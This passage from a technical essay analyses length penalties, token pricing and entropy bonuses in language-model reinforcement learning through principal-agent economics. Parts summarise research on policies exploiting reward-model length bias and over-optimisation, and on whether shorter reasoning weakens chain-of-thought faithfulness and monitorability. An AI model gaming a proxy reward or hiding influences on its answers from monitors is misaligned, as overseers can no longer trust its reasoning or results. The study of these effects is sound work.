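Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from training on human feedback comes from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on general questions, technical questions and dialogue. Average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on the general questions, from 203 to 257 on the technical ones and from 59 to 94 in dialogue. When they compared rewards only among answers of similar length, 2 per cent of the increase in reward remained on the general questions, 27 per cent in dialogue and 53 per cent on the technical questions. The rest came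 from the shift to longer answers.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored an answer only by how close it came to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56 per cent of the time on general questions, against 58 per cent after ordinary training. For dialogue, the figures were 64 and 63 per cent. They warn that these judges may also favour long answers.

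Their length penalty replaced the reward *r* with

*r + (1 − n/N)·σ*

where *N* is a length they did not want answers to exceed and σ is a running estimate of how widely the rewards spread. Each token therefore costs σ/N. In dialogue the penalty cut average length from 94 to 72 tokens, but the judges preferred the result to ordinary training only 44 per cent of the time. On both kinds of question, the reward failed to rise during training. For the general questions this is easy to understand, since almost nothing but length had been raising the reward. It is harder to explain for the technical questions, where other features accounted for half the gain.

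The right λ here depends on how much the reward model overvalues length. Suppose each extra token adds 0.005 to the score, of which 0.002 reflects useful detail and 0.003 is bias. The designer should then set λ = 0.003. But the designer can see only the total of 0.005, and setting λ that high would make answers shorter than users want. Singhal and colleagues also tried to remove the bias at its source, by balancing the preference data so that longer answers did not win more often. On general questions, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, hardly better than guessing, because the model had learned little apart from length.

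A length correction also leaves other errors in place. Direct preference optimisation trains a policy on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, without a separate reward model. Its loss function comes from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, so β still governs how far the policy moves. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024) trained models this way to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. The models' win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew.

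A length correction changed a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate at each level of divergence, but the win rate still rose and then fell as divergence grew. Rafailov and colleagues think the correction might even have made over-optimisation worse. The corrected model did better than the uncorrected one in comparisons that allowed for length, but worse at small divergences. They conclude that length is only one of the features a policy can exploit.

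They also found that length explained more of the change in behaviour when the model was small or when β kept it close to the reference policy. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity to change relies on the simplest feature available. If so, a stronger KL penalty would not remove the need for a length correction, because a disproportionate share of the small change it allows would be in length.

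### Charging for computation

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The developer pays for this computation. Arora and Zanette (2025) point out in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* that even a large technology company might have to run such a model at a loss to match a competitor's offering. Users also wait longer for long answers.

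Let a correct answer be worth *v* dollars to the designer and let each token cost *c* dollars. If the policy answers correctly with probability *p* after *n* tokens, the designer gains *v·p − c·n* on average. Dividing by *v* does not change which length is best, and gives

*p − (c/v)·n*

This is the training objective when a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and λ = c/v. The designer bears the cost and passes it on to the policy as a price, so the policy's objective includes the full value and the full cost, as when an employer sells the firm to the agent, but without an upfront payment.

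The length penalty is the closest of the designer's penalties to a real effort cost, because a developer can calculate the cost of a token from a computing bill, while the harm done by a nat of KL divergence is hard to measure.

A constant price per token is right only if each token takes about the same computation. Arora and Zanette note that attention, which relates each token to the ones before it, makes total computation grow with the square of the length, so later tokens would take more. Newer designs have reduced this increase. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the computation for one more token rises by only a quarter when the preceding text grows from 4,000 to a million tokens.

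### How many tokens a problem should get

Suppose the probability of a correct answer after *n* tokens is *1 − exp(−n/τ)*. The number τ measures difficulty, since after τ tokens the probability is 63 per cent and after 3τ it is 95 per cent. The best length maximises

*1 − exp(−n/τ) − λ·n*

One more token raises the probability by *exp(−n/τ)/τ* and costs λ. Setting the two equal gives

*n = τ·ln(1/(λτ))*

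and the accuracy at that length is *1 − λτ*. With λ = 0.0002, the results are as follows.

| Difficulty τ | Best length (tokens) | Accuracy | Token charge | Accuracy minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 644 | 96% | 0.129 | 0.831 |
| 1,000 | 1,609 | 80% | 0.322 | 0.478 |
| 2,000 | 1,833 | 60% | 0.367 | 0.233 |
| 3,000 | 1,532 | 40% | 0.306 | 0.094 |
| 4,000 | 893 | 20% | 0.179 | 0.021 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

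Under the best policy, response length first rises with difficulty and then falls. For the hardest problem, the first token raises the probability of success by 0.0002, which exactly equals the penalty per token, and every later token adds less. The best policy therefore doesn't attempt that problem.

Setting λ too high does more damage than setting it too low, the reverse of the KL example. Suppose the real cost per token is 0.0002 in the problem with τ = 2,000. Setting λ to twice that shortens the answer to 446 tokens and reduces the designer's net gain from 0.233 to 0.111. Setting λ to half that lengthens the answer to 3,219 tokens and reduces the gain only to 0.156, because the extra tokens still raise accuracy a little and their cost grows only in proportion to their number.

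DeepSeek derives its penalty in nearly the same way. It sets the gain in solve probability from one more token equal to the token's price, and assumes that the gain decays exponentially with length. The system prompt contains an effort level between 1 and 100, and the price per token falls exponentially as the level rises. Dividing the price by *e*, about 2.7, adds τ tokens to the best length. For the easy problem, where τ = 200, the best length would rise from 644 to 844 tokens. For the abandoned problem, it would rise from zero to 5,000 tokens, with a 63 per cent chance of success. DeepSeek offers customers three of these levels, called low, high and max.

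### When abandoning a problem is a mistake

If λ equals c/v, the cost of a token divided by the value of a correct answer, abandoning a hard problem is efficient. For example, if a million tokens cost 10 dollars and a correct answer is worth 5 cents, the right λ is 0.0002. No number of tokens spent on the hardest problem would then earn back their cost.

But a designer usually sets one λ for all prompts and rewards each correct answer equally. If the answer to the hard problem is worth 5 dollars, the right λ for it is 0.000002. The best answer is then about 23,000 tokens long, costs 23 cents and is correct 99 per cent of the time. Abandoning the problem loses the designer about 4.72 dollars. Economists would call this a distortion, and it would be common if hard questions tend to be more valuable.

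Giving up on a problem can also be a mistake because training may change τ. Suppose the policy solves a problem in one attempt out of fifty at the start of a run. All fifty attempts incur the length penalty and only one earns the reward, so the algorithm shortens the answers. The policy then stops producing the rare successes from which it could have learned to solve the problem in fewer tokens. Starting with a small penalty and increasing it later would avoid this.

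Under the formula, every problem has some return on its first tokens, but a proof may need several thousand tokens of setup before it has any chance of success. The return on the first token is then zero even when the finished proof is well worth its length penalty, so the designer has to compare the total penalty with the total benefit.

### The prices in actual training runs

A flat price per token that suits short problems is far too high for long ones. At its lower effort settings, DeepSeek's model wrote 29,100 tokens per response on a set of very hard mathematics problems. With λ = 0.0002, the deduction would be 5.8, nearly six times the reward for a correct answer. Developers have modified the flat price in several ways, each of which changes which answers incur the penalty.

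Arora and Zanette charge only for correct answers. In their reward,

*correct × (1 − w·f(n))*

A wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, and a correct one earns 1 − *wf*, where *w* is a weight below 1 and *f* rises from 0 to 1 as the answer gets longer compared with other correct answers to the same prompt. A long correct answer still earns more than a wrong one, so the best policy never abandons a problem it could solve. Its accuracy provably stays at 100 per cent if the model can represent any distribution over responses and every prompt has a correct response available. The drawback is that the policy has no incentive to shorten wrong answers, even when the developer pays for 30,000 tokens of failed reasoning.

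Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length in the prompt and used the reward

*correct − λ·|target − n|*

with λ = 0.0003. An answer 1,000 tokens too short loses 0.3, the same as one that is 1,000 tokens too long. This is a fine for missing a target, and it has little to do with the cost of tokens. A variant called L1-Max multiplies *correct* by a number between 0 and 1 that is 0.5 at the target, higher for shorter answers and lower for longer ones. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the developers of that commercial model trained it with both rewards.

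Kimi's developers introduced a group length penalty, which scores each answer by its position between the shortest and the longest answer to the same prompt. With a weight of *w*, a correct answer gains *w/2* for being the shortest and loses *w/2* for being the longest. A wrong answer can lose reward for being long but never gains any for being short. When the answers range from 1,000 to 9,000 tokens, a correct answer gains *w*/8,000 for each token it saves. Once training has narrowed the range to 200 tokens, it gains *w*/200, forty times as much. Economists call pay by rank a tournament, and this one keeps pushing answers to be shorter however short they have become, even though the developer's cost per token has not changed.

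Other methods set a lower price per token on hard problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the adaptive length penalty, which multiplies the price by the share of attempts that solve the prompt. If training treats this share as fixed, the optimal accuracy in the exponential model changes from *1 − λτ* to *1/(1 + λτ)*. The hard problem (τ = 5,000) then gets about 3,470 tokens and a 50 per cent chance of success instead of no tokens, while the easy problem barely changes. A token costs the developer the same on any problem, so the lower price subsidises hard ones. This makes sense if hard answers are worth more or if the policy still has something to learn from them.

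DeepSeek caps the deduction. If the cap were 0.5 and λ were 0.0002, the deduction would stop growing at 2,500 tokens. On the problem with τ = 5,000, a 25,000-token answer would succeed 99 per cent of the time and lose only 0.5, so the cap would change the best policy from using no tokens to using as many as the system allows. The report acknowledges that the marginal price is zero above the cap and that its derivation does not cover that region.

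Dividing scores by their standard deviation can also override the price the designer sets on length. Suppose every answer to a prompt is correct, and the rewards under Arora and Zanette's formula are spread evenly between *1 − w* and 1. The shortest answer is then *w/2* above the average and the standard deviation is *w/√12*, so its normalized score is √3 whatever *w* is. In their runs, this step made answers shrink quickly and accuracy fall sharply, so they left it out.

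### What the price did to accuracy

The following table compares long and short settings in three studies. The DeepSeek figures are for one model at two effort levels. The others are for models trained with different length penalties, or with none.

| Source | Test | Tokens per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | MATH (standard problems) | 4,000 to 2,800 | about 1% lower |
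| Arora and Zanette | AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 14,000 to 9,000 | about 2% lower |
| Nohara and colleagues | AIME 2024 | over 12,000 to 6,600 | up from 19.5% to 24.7% |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | MathArena Apex 2025 (very hard problems) | 86,100 to 29,100 | down from 65.6% to 25.3% |

The two DeepSeek results correspond to τ values of about 81,000 and 100,000 tokens in the exponential model. The fit is rough because accuracy rose somewhat faster with length than a single τ would predict. The same change in effort made little difference on easier tests. Accuracy on the science questions in GPQA Diamond changed by 1.3 points.

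Arora and Zanette's penalty also shortened answers far more on easy problems. With *w* = 0.2, tokens fell by 77 per cent on school-level problems and 22 per cent on AIME, compared with training without a length penalty. The largest weight they tried, 0.4, reduced accuracy more, and they suspect that answers shortened too quickly for the model to adapt. Aggarwal and Welleck's model scored about 1 per cent below the same model trained without a length target, mainly because of a gap on AIME, where the unrestricted model could write very long answers. L1-Max closed the gap, often with as little as half the tokens of the version that aims at an exact length.

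The rise in accuracy in the third row of the table contradicts the exponential model, in which more tokens always help. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three models with several penalties at many strengths, on mathematics and programming. In many of these settings, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. Longer reasoning made the most common answer to a problem more often correct, but it also made individual attempts differ from that answer more often. Taking the most common of several long answers would recover the lost accuracy but multiply the number of tokens used.

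In such cases a moderate λ improves accuracy and saves money, so the designer faces no trade-off until accuracy peaks. The peak comes at a different length for each model and test, and Nohara and colleagues found it only by training many models.

The result also depends on how the penalty is distributed across reasoning steps. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a uniform penalty on every step severely reduced accuracy on AIME, probably because it discouraged the long chains that hard problems need. Weighting the penalty by each step's estimated contribution cut the average length from 4,676 to 3,486 tokens at the same accuracy.

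### What shorter reasoning leaves out

A length penalty discourages a model from checking its answer as well as from rambling. *StartLux-Decision* (2026), which trains models on decision tasks, found that a 512-token soft budget halved the length of the reasoning and lowered accuracy to 52.9 per cent. Without a length penalty, accuracy was 61.7 per cent, but the reasoning was 40 per cent longer and about a third of the answers hit the 4,096-token limit before finishing. Short reasoning did the clearest harm on tasks that need a lot of computation. Nohara and colleagues' results also suggest that models were answering early. In most of the settings they examined closely, when reasoning was shortest, attempts at a problem were scattered over many answers and the most common answer was more often wrong.

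People and monitoring programs also read the chain of thought to see how a model reached its answer. Training rewards usually give no credit for making this easy, so a length penalty might remove the parts that overseers need. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) points out that standard tests of efficient reasoning do not measure such side effects.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with a hard cutoff, with L1's target lengths and with the Kimi group penalty. To measure how well a model's reasoning explains its decisions, they asked other models to predict its answer to a related question, first without its reasoning on the original question and then with it. The score is the share of prediction errors that the reasoning removes. If the reasoning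 raises prediction accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent, errors fall from 40 to 30 per cent and the score is 25 per cent.

The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. With L1's targets, one model's reasoning became about 70 per cent shorter, and its score fell from 38.4 to about 21 per cent. But the amount of shortening was a poor predictor of the change in score. The group penalty shortened another model's reasoning by 65 per cent, and that model's score rose from 29.8 to 33.1 per cent.

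The larger cause was that the trained models more often gave different answers when asked the same question again, and no explanation can make such answers predictable. Before training, one model predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for almost nobody else. After L1 training at a medium budget, it predicted diabetes in 91 per cent of attempts for these patients, about half for those with prediabetic glucose and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably.

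A second test checked whether the reasoning reveals outside influence. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added hints to the prompts, such as a claim that most of a doctor's colleagues favour a particular wrong diagnosis. Another model then read only the reasoning and judged whether the hint had changed the answer. The trained models acknowledged the hints about as often as before, except when training had made their reasoning far shorter than the original model's. Acknowledging a hint may take only a sentence, so leaving it out would barely shorten the reasoning.

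These results are reassuring about moderate compression, but none of the three methods applies the same penalty to every token. The cutoff does not penalise answers that finish in time, and L1 penalises answers for being too short as well as too long. A flat λ would push every answer to be shorter, including those already short, but Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test one.

If overseers rely on the reasoning, its tokens have a value that the computing bill leaves out. A developer who pays 10 dollars per million tokens for computing, and would pay 4 dollars per million for the chance to inspect them, should base λ on a net cost of 6 dollars. The value of inspection is much harder to determine than the computing cost.

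## Entropy bonuses as a charge for becoming predictable

An entropy bonus pays the policy for keeping its answers varied. Entropy measures how hard it is to guess what the policy will do. For a policy π it is

*H(π) = −Σ π(y)·log π(y)*

where the sum runs over all possible responses and the unit is again the nat. A policy that always gives the same response has zero entropy. The reference policy that answers tersely 80 per cent of the time and in detail 20 per cent has 0.500 nats. An even split has log 2, or 0.693 nats, the most that two options allow. With the bonus, training maximises

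*E[r] + α·H(π)*

where α is the payment per nat.

### Entropy as distance from random choice

Suppose there are *N* possible responses, and let *u* be the policy that picks one at random, giving each a probability of 1/N. The divergence of π from *u* is

*KL(π, u) = Σ π(y)·log(N·π(y)) = log N + Σ π(y)·log π(y)*

The last sum is −H(π), so

*H(π) = log N − KL(π, u)*

The 80–20 policy, for example, has a KL divergence of 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 nats from the even split *u*. Since the policy cannot change log N, rewarding each nat of entropy by α has the same effect as penalizing each nat of divergence from *u* by α. An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy.

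With no reward, an entropy bonus would lead the policy to pick every token uniformly at random and produce gibberish, whereas an ordinary KL penalty would lead it to keep its old behaviour.

### The best policy with both terms

A designer can use a KL penalty and an entropy bonus together, and maximise

*E[r] + α·H(π) − β·KL(π, π0)*

Collecting the terms in log π gives

*Σ π(y)·[r(y) + β·log π0(y) − (α+β)·log π(y)]*

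Now define a distribution *q* by

*q(y) = π0(y)^(β/(α+β)) · exp(r(y)/(α+β)) / Z*

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective becomes *(α+β)·log Z − (α+β)·KL(π, q)*, so *q* is the best policy, by the same argument as for the KL penalty alone.

Compared with the KL-only solution, the formula divides the reward by α+β instead of β, which weakens the incentive. It also raises the reference probabilities to a power below one, which flattens them and weakens the pull towards π0. The table below gives the share of detailed answers in the two-response example.

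| KL penalty β | Entropy bonus α | Equal rewards | Detailed answer scores 1 point more | Detailed answer scores 3 points more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 40.5% | 83% |
| 2 | 0 | 20% | 29% | 53% |
| 1 | 1 | 33% | 45% | 69% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 73% | 95% |

In the second and third rows, one more point of reward multiplies the odds of a detailed answer by 1.65, so the incentive is equally weak. But a larger β keeps the policy close to its earlier behaviour, whereas the entropy bonus moves it towards an even split before it receives any reward.

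Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, derive the same formula for reasoning models and describe the bonus as global smoothing that favours no response in particular. The formula supports this description, because *q* is the KL-only solution raised to the power β/(α+β) and rescaled, so the bonus never changes which of two responses is more probable.

In the normal-distribution example, where the KL penalty matched the worker's effort cost exactly, the two effects cancel. Adding the bonus leaves the best policy's mean at *b/β* but raises its variance from 1 to *(α+β)/β*. If *b* is 1 and both weights are 0.5, the worker's effort (the mean) stays at 2, while the luck in the output (the variance) doubles.

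### One good token among 100,000

Random choice does little harm when there are only a few options. Take a single decision with no KL penalty, where one option scores *g* more than all the others. The best policy chooses it with probability

*exp(g/α) / (exp(g/α) + N − 1)*

The probability of the good option reaches one half when the reward gap *g* equals *α·log(N − 1)*. With ten options, as in a simple video game, the gap has to be 2.2α. With 100,000 possible tokens, it has to be 11.5α, or 16.1α for the good token to get 99 per cent of the probability.

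The required reward gap grows with the length of the answer. If a 500-token answer has to be right at every token, the gap must exceed 500 × 11.5α, or about 5,760α. At α = 0.001 that is 5.8 points, but a correct answer typically earns 1, so the best policy under this objective would write random tokens. Real problems have many correct answers, but this helps little, since having ten good tokens at every step only reduces the figure per token from 11.5α to 9.2α.

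A KL penalty protects against this only if it is much larger than the bonus. Suppose the reference policy gives the good token 90 per cent and spreads the rest evenly over the other 99,999 tokens. If all tokens earn the same reward and α equals β, the good token's share falls to 0.9 per cent. If α is a tenth of β, it falls to 72 per cent. A real model spreads the remaining probability less evenly, so the good token's share would fall by less.

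In practice, training starts from a capable model and stops long before it reaches the best policy, so a small bonus may never do this damage. Whether it does depends on the size of α and the length of the run.

### Entropy collapse

Developers accept these risks because a policy learns only from the answers it generates. If it uses the better of two methods once in a hundred answers, a batch of eight answers to a prompt has a 92 per cent chance of not including it. The more familiar method keeps earning reward and becomes more probable. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves for a simplified policy that the gradient, which sets the size of each training step, is at most twice the entropy. A policy with no entropy therefore stops learning, even if it hasn't found the best answer.

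Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how quickly entropy falls during training. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. After 800 steps, both were more than 90 per cent complete.

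They also found that one curve fitted the whole of each run:

*accuracy = b − a·exp(H)*

where H is the average entropy per token and *a* and *b* are constants for each model and dataset. The quantity exp(H) is the number of equally likely options that would give the same entropy, so 0.693 nats corresponds to two options. When entropy runs out, exp(H) is 1 and accuracy cannot rise above *b − a*. Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy trades entropy for reward.

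Accuracy and entropy both change steadily during training, so the curve does not show that falling entropy causes the gains. It also covers only runs without intervention. When the researchers restrained a few tokens, entropy stayed more than ten times higher than in ordinary training and accuracy improved, but they found no general relationship between accuracy and the level of entropy they maintained.

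They chose those tokens by working out which ones cause entropy to fall. If an already likely token appears in a high-scoring answer, training makes it likelier still and entropy falls. If a rare token appears in one, entropy rises. The first effect is larger, and a tiny share of tokens causes most of the loss. Penalising change on one token in 500 raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average over seven tests from 38.6 to 40.6 per cent. For a 32-billion-parameter model, penalising change on one token in 5,000 raised the average from 45.8 to 52.2 per cent.

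A policy whose entropy has collapsed may also be overconfident. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the models whose entropy fell furthest were the worst calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy least well.

### Experiments with a plain bonus

Cui and colleagues also tried the ordinary entropy bonus. With α at 0.0001 or 0.001, the bonus hardly affected entropy, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. At 0.005 entropy held steady, but the model did no better than the alternatives they compared.

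Other papers have had similar trouble with the narrow range of workable coefficients. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that a simple bonus often led to disordered and incoherent text. In *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026), a coefficient of 0.05 raised entropy to its maximum, log N, where the policy chooses uniformly. Higher entropy also doesn't guarantee better answers. In *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), a uniform bonus raised entropy without a matching gain in accuracy.

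Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, tested whether the effect of an entropy bonus depends on the length of the answer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on MATH and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and varied the bonus coefficient α and the maximum answer length. With α at 0.001 or 0.0001, the bonus helped at short limits of 512 tokens on MATH and 32 on Countdown. On MATH, every value of α reduced accuracy once the limit reached 4,096 tokens. On Countdown with a 512-token limit, α = 0.01 reduced accuracy to zero, compared with 64.1 per cent without a bonus.

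Their explanation is that the bonus shifts a little probability to tokens that make no sense, which at any given point is nearly all of the roughly 150,000 in the vocabulary. If these bad tokens get a thousandth of the probability at each step, an answer avoids all of them 97 per cent of the time over 32 tokens, 60 per cent over 512 and 2 per cent over 4,096. This assumes that a single bad token ruins the answer. A model can sometimes recover from one, so the real decline should be slower.

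Huang and colleagues' remedy is to reward entropy only among the most plausible tokens, in one version just the top two. In terms of the identity above, this replaces random choice over the whole vocabulary with random choice over a short list. They report that this beat both plain PPO and PPO with the ordinary bonus.

Shen also leaves the least likely tokens out of the bonus and adjusts the bonus's coefficient during training to keep entropy within a set range. He compared this with plain GRPO and with a fixed ordinary bonus on two 1.5-billion-parameter models. The scores, averaged over six mathematics tests, were as follows.

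| Model | GRPO | Ordinary bonus | Restricted, adjusted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-math | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled-Qwen | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.4% |

The ordinary bonus gained less than a point in either case, and Shen chose each method's best checkpoint by its test scores, which inflates the results of all three. The source of the larger gain is also unclear. For the first model he left out a third of the vocabulary, which would reduce log N only from 11.5 to 11.1 if there were 100,000 tokens. In a separate comparison, a fixed coefficient scored about as well as an adjusted one, though answers became longer with the fixed coefficient.

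The bonus has done better in some settings. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) trained an agent that answers questions about images and can use tools to examine them. Applying the bonus only when entropy dropped below a target gave the best accuracy of the methods compared, 62.9 per cent on a test of spatial reasoning. With the same bonus but no tools, the agent reached 57.8 per cent, so the benefit seems to depend on having something useful to explore. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that developers have achieved strong results with and without entropy bonuses, and calls their role in training language models unclear.

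### When the bonus makes failure attractive

The bonus can also change which outcomes the policy aims for. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) show this with a small example in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. An agent chooses a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, where the agent chooses again and earns 1 if the second number is between −0.1 and 0.1, but loses 20 otherwise. A positive number leads to a bad state, where the agent loses 1 whatever it chooses next.

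The right plan is to go to the good state and choose carefully. But when the objective includes the entropy of later choices, the bad state gets a larger bonus, because every choice there is equally good. The entropy of a uniformly random choice over an interval is the logarithm of its width. Ignoring a slight discount on later rewards, the good state is worth *1 + α·log 0.2* and the bad one *−1 + α·log 2*. With α = 1 these are −0.61 and −0.31, so the policy that maximizes this objective goes to the bad state more than half the time. Below α = 0.87, the good state is worth more.

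Soft actor-critic, an algorithm that maximises reward and entropy together, settled on the wrong half in this example, while PPO found the right one. Zhang and colleagues also prove that anyone can add states to a task to make the best policy under the bonus do whatever they like at a chosen point, without changing the policy that earns the most reward. Such traps are therefore possible, but the proof doesn't establish how common they are. They did find a failure in simulated control of a quadrotor drone. Soft actor-critic learned to fly it under a simplified model of the physics but always failed under a realistic one, where PPO could succeed.

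Language-model training is less prone to this trap because its usual bonus rewards entropy at each token given the text so far. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that such a bonus encourages uncertainty in the policy's current state, whereas an objective like soft actor-critic's also rewards earlier actions for leading to high-entropy states later. It criticises the usual bonus for a different fault, favouring surprising tokens even in answers that fail the check.

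### Paying for exploration

Economists have studied how to pay people to try new things. In Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011), an agent chooses in each of two periods whether to shirk, use a familiar method or try a new one. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a success would show that it is better than the old one.

Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time, and the new one is equally likely to work 80 per cent of the time or never. Using the familiar method twice gives 1 success on average. Trying the new method gives an average of 0.4 successes in the first period. The agent then keeps it after a success and returns to the familiar method after a failure, which gives another 0.62 on average. The total is 1.02, so trying the new method is worthwhile even though it gives fewer successes on average in the first period.

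Ordinary performance pay discourages exploration because it punishes early failure, which is likely when an agent explores. Manso finds that the best contract for exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for long-term success. Under this contract, an agent who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation*, Ederer and Manso report a laboratory experiment in which such a scheme led to more innovation and better performance than either a fixed wage or standard performance pay.

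Like Manso's contract, the entropy bonus rewards variety whether or not an answer succeeds, which offsets some of the pressure against methods that fail at first. But Manso's agent needs an incentive because both methods have private costs. He notes that if neither method cost the agent anything, there would be no conflict of interest, and the agent would experiment as much as the principal wanted. A policy has no such costs. It under-explores because the training algorithm reinforces whatever scored well in the latest batch and gives no weight to what might be learned from a failed attempt.

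A failed experiment also does less harm in training than in a firm. An employer loses output, while a developer loses only the computation, since nobody uses the answers. This strengthens the case for exploring early in a run, but gives no reason to keep the final policy random. An entropy bonus with a constant α keeps it random, because it penalizes predictability as much in the last step as in the first. Manso's contract is closer to a bonus that shrinks during training, or to the method in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, which ties the credit for exploring to whether answers pass the check.

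The entropy bonus is a poor match for an effort cost because, as with the KL penalty, precision takes no effort from the policy. A predictable answer to a mathematics problem usually doesn't harm the designer either, so there is no true cost that α should equal. In open-ended writing, however, users may want variety for its own sake, and each nat of entropy lost would then be a real harm. Even there, random choice among tokens is the wrong reference, because users want variety among good answers.

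## Whether an imperfect reward calls for weak incentives

Contracts for commercial buildings often include a bonus for finishing on time, but contracts for home remodelling rarely do, although delays are common and very disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, attribute the difference to what the customer can check besides the finishing date. A commercial buyer can specify and monitor the quality of the work. A homeowner can measure the finishing date but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, so a bonus for speed would draw the builder's effort away from both.

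This is the main economic argument for weak incentives when a measure is poor. It carries over to a language model trained on a flawed proxy reward only if a stronger incentive makes the policy worse at whatever the reward misses. A large β would then correspond to the builder's fixed price.

### Why paying for one task can hurt another

Suppose a builder is content to work eight hours a day for a fixed price and will divide the hours as the customer asks. The value of the job is the hours spent on speed multiplied by the hours spent on care, so four hours on each gives 16. If the customer adds a small bonus for speed, the builder doesn't mind moving hours from care to speed and earns a little money by doing so. All eight hours go to speed, and the job is worth zero. The customer therefore does best to offer no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a builder who doesn't mind risk, and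 it holds even if the customer can measure the finishing date perfectly.

The example is extreme because the builder cares only about total hours. For other costs of effort, let *B₁* be the value to the employer of one more unit of a measured task and *B₂* the value of one more unit of an unmeasured task. If the worker doesn't mind risk and does some of the unmeasured work unpaid, Holmstrom and Milgrom's best pay per unit of the measured task is

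*B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂*

Here *C₁₂* is how much one more unit of the measured task raises the marginal cost of the unmeasured one, and *C₂₂* is how much one more unit of the unmeasured task raises its own marginal cost. The ratio *C₁₂*/*C₂₂* is the amount of unmeasured work that each unit of measured work displaces. If both tasks are worth 1 per unit and each unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, the best pay is 0.5 per unit. If the tasks don't interact, the employer should pay the full value of the measured task, however badly the other is measured. If doing one task makes the other easier, the employer should pay more than the measured task's full value.

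Some evidence fits this account. Owners of franchised fast-food restaurants keep at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that paying managers strongly for sales would lead them to neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure and which a franchise owner has reason to protect anyway. Other explanations are possible, and they concede that clauses on timely completion may be rare in home building because customers keep changing the design. Prendergast (1999) reports that recent studies had found workers shifting towards the activities their pay rewards, and that economists therefore expect complex jobs to lack explicit performance pay.

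### The best piece rate for a distorted measure

Even when tasks don't compete, a measure can mislead by rewarding worthless work. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) characterises performance measures by their distortion and risk. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) works through a version without risk. A worker chooses two actions, *a₁* and *a₂*, at a cost of *(a₁² + a₂²)/2*. The value to the employer is *f₁a₁ + f₂a₂*, and the measure is *g₁a₁ + g₂a₂*.

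At a piece rate of *b*, the worker chooses *a₁ = b·g₁* and *a₂ = b·g₂*. The value minus the cost of effort is then

*b·(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) − b²·(g₁² + g₂²)/2*

which is highest at

*b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)/(g₁² + g₂²)*

or *f·g/|g|²* for short. In 1992 Sears abolished a scheme that paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised, after mechanics had misled customers into unnecessary repairs. Suppose a necessary repair is worth 1 to the firm, an unnecessary one is worth −0.5 because it drives customers away, and the measure counts both alike. The best piece rate is then 0.5/2, or 0.25. At that rate the scheme creates a surplus of 0.0625. At 0.5 it creates nothing, and at 1 it loses 0.5. If an unnecessary repair did as much harm as a necessary one did good, the best rate would be zero.

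*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) extends the formula to cases where effort on one task changes the worker's cost of effort on another. The quality of a measure then depends on the worker's costs as well as on what it counts. In Budde's example, one distorted measure can achieve half of the ideal surplus when the tasks are independent and three-quarters when doing one makes the other easier.

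### The same calculation for a policy

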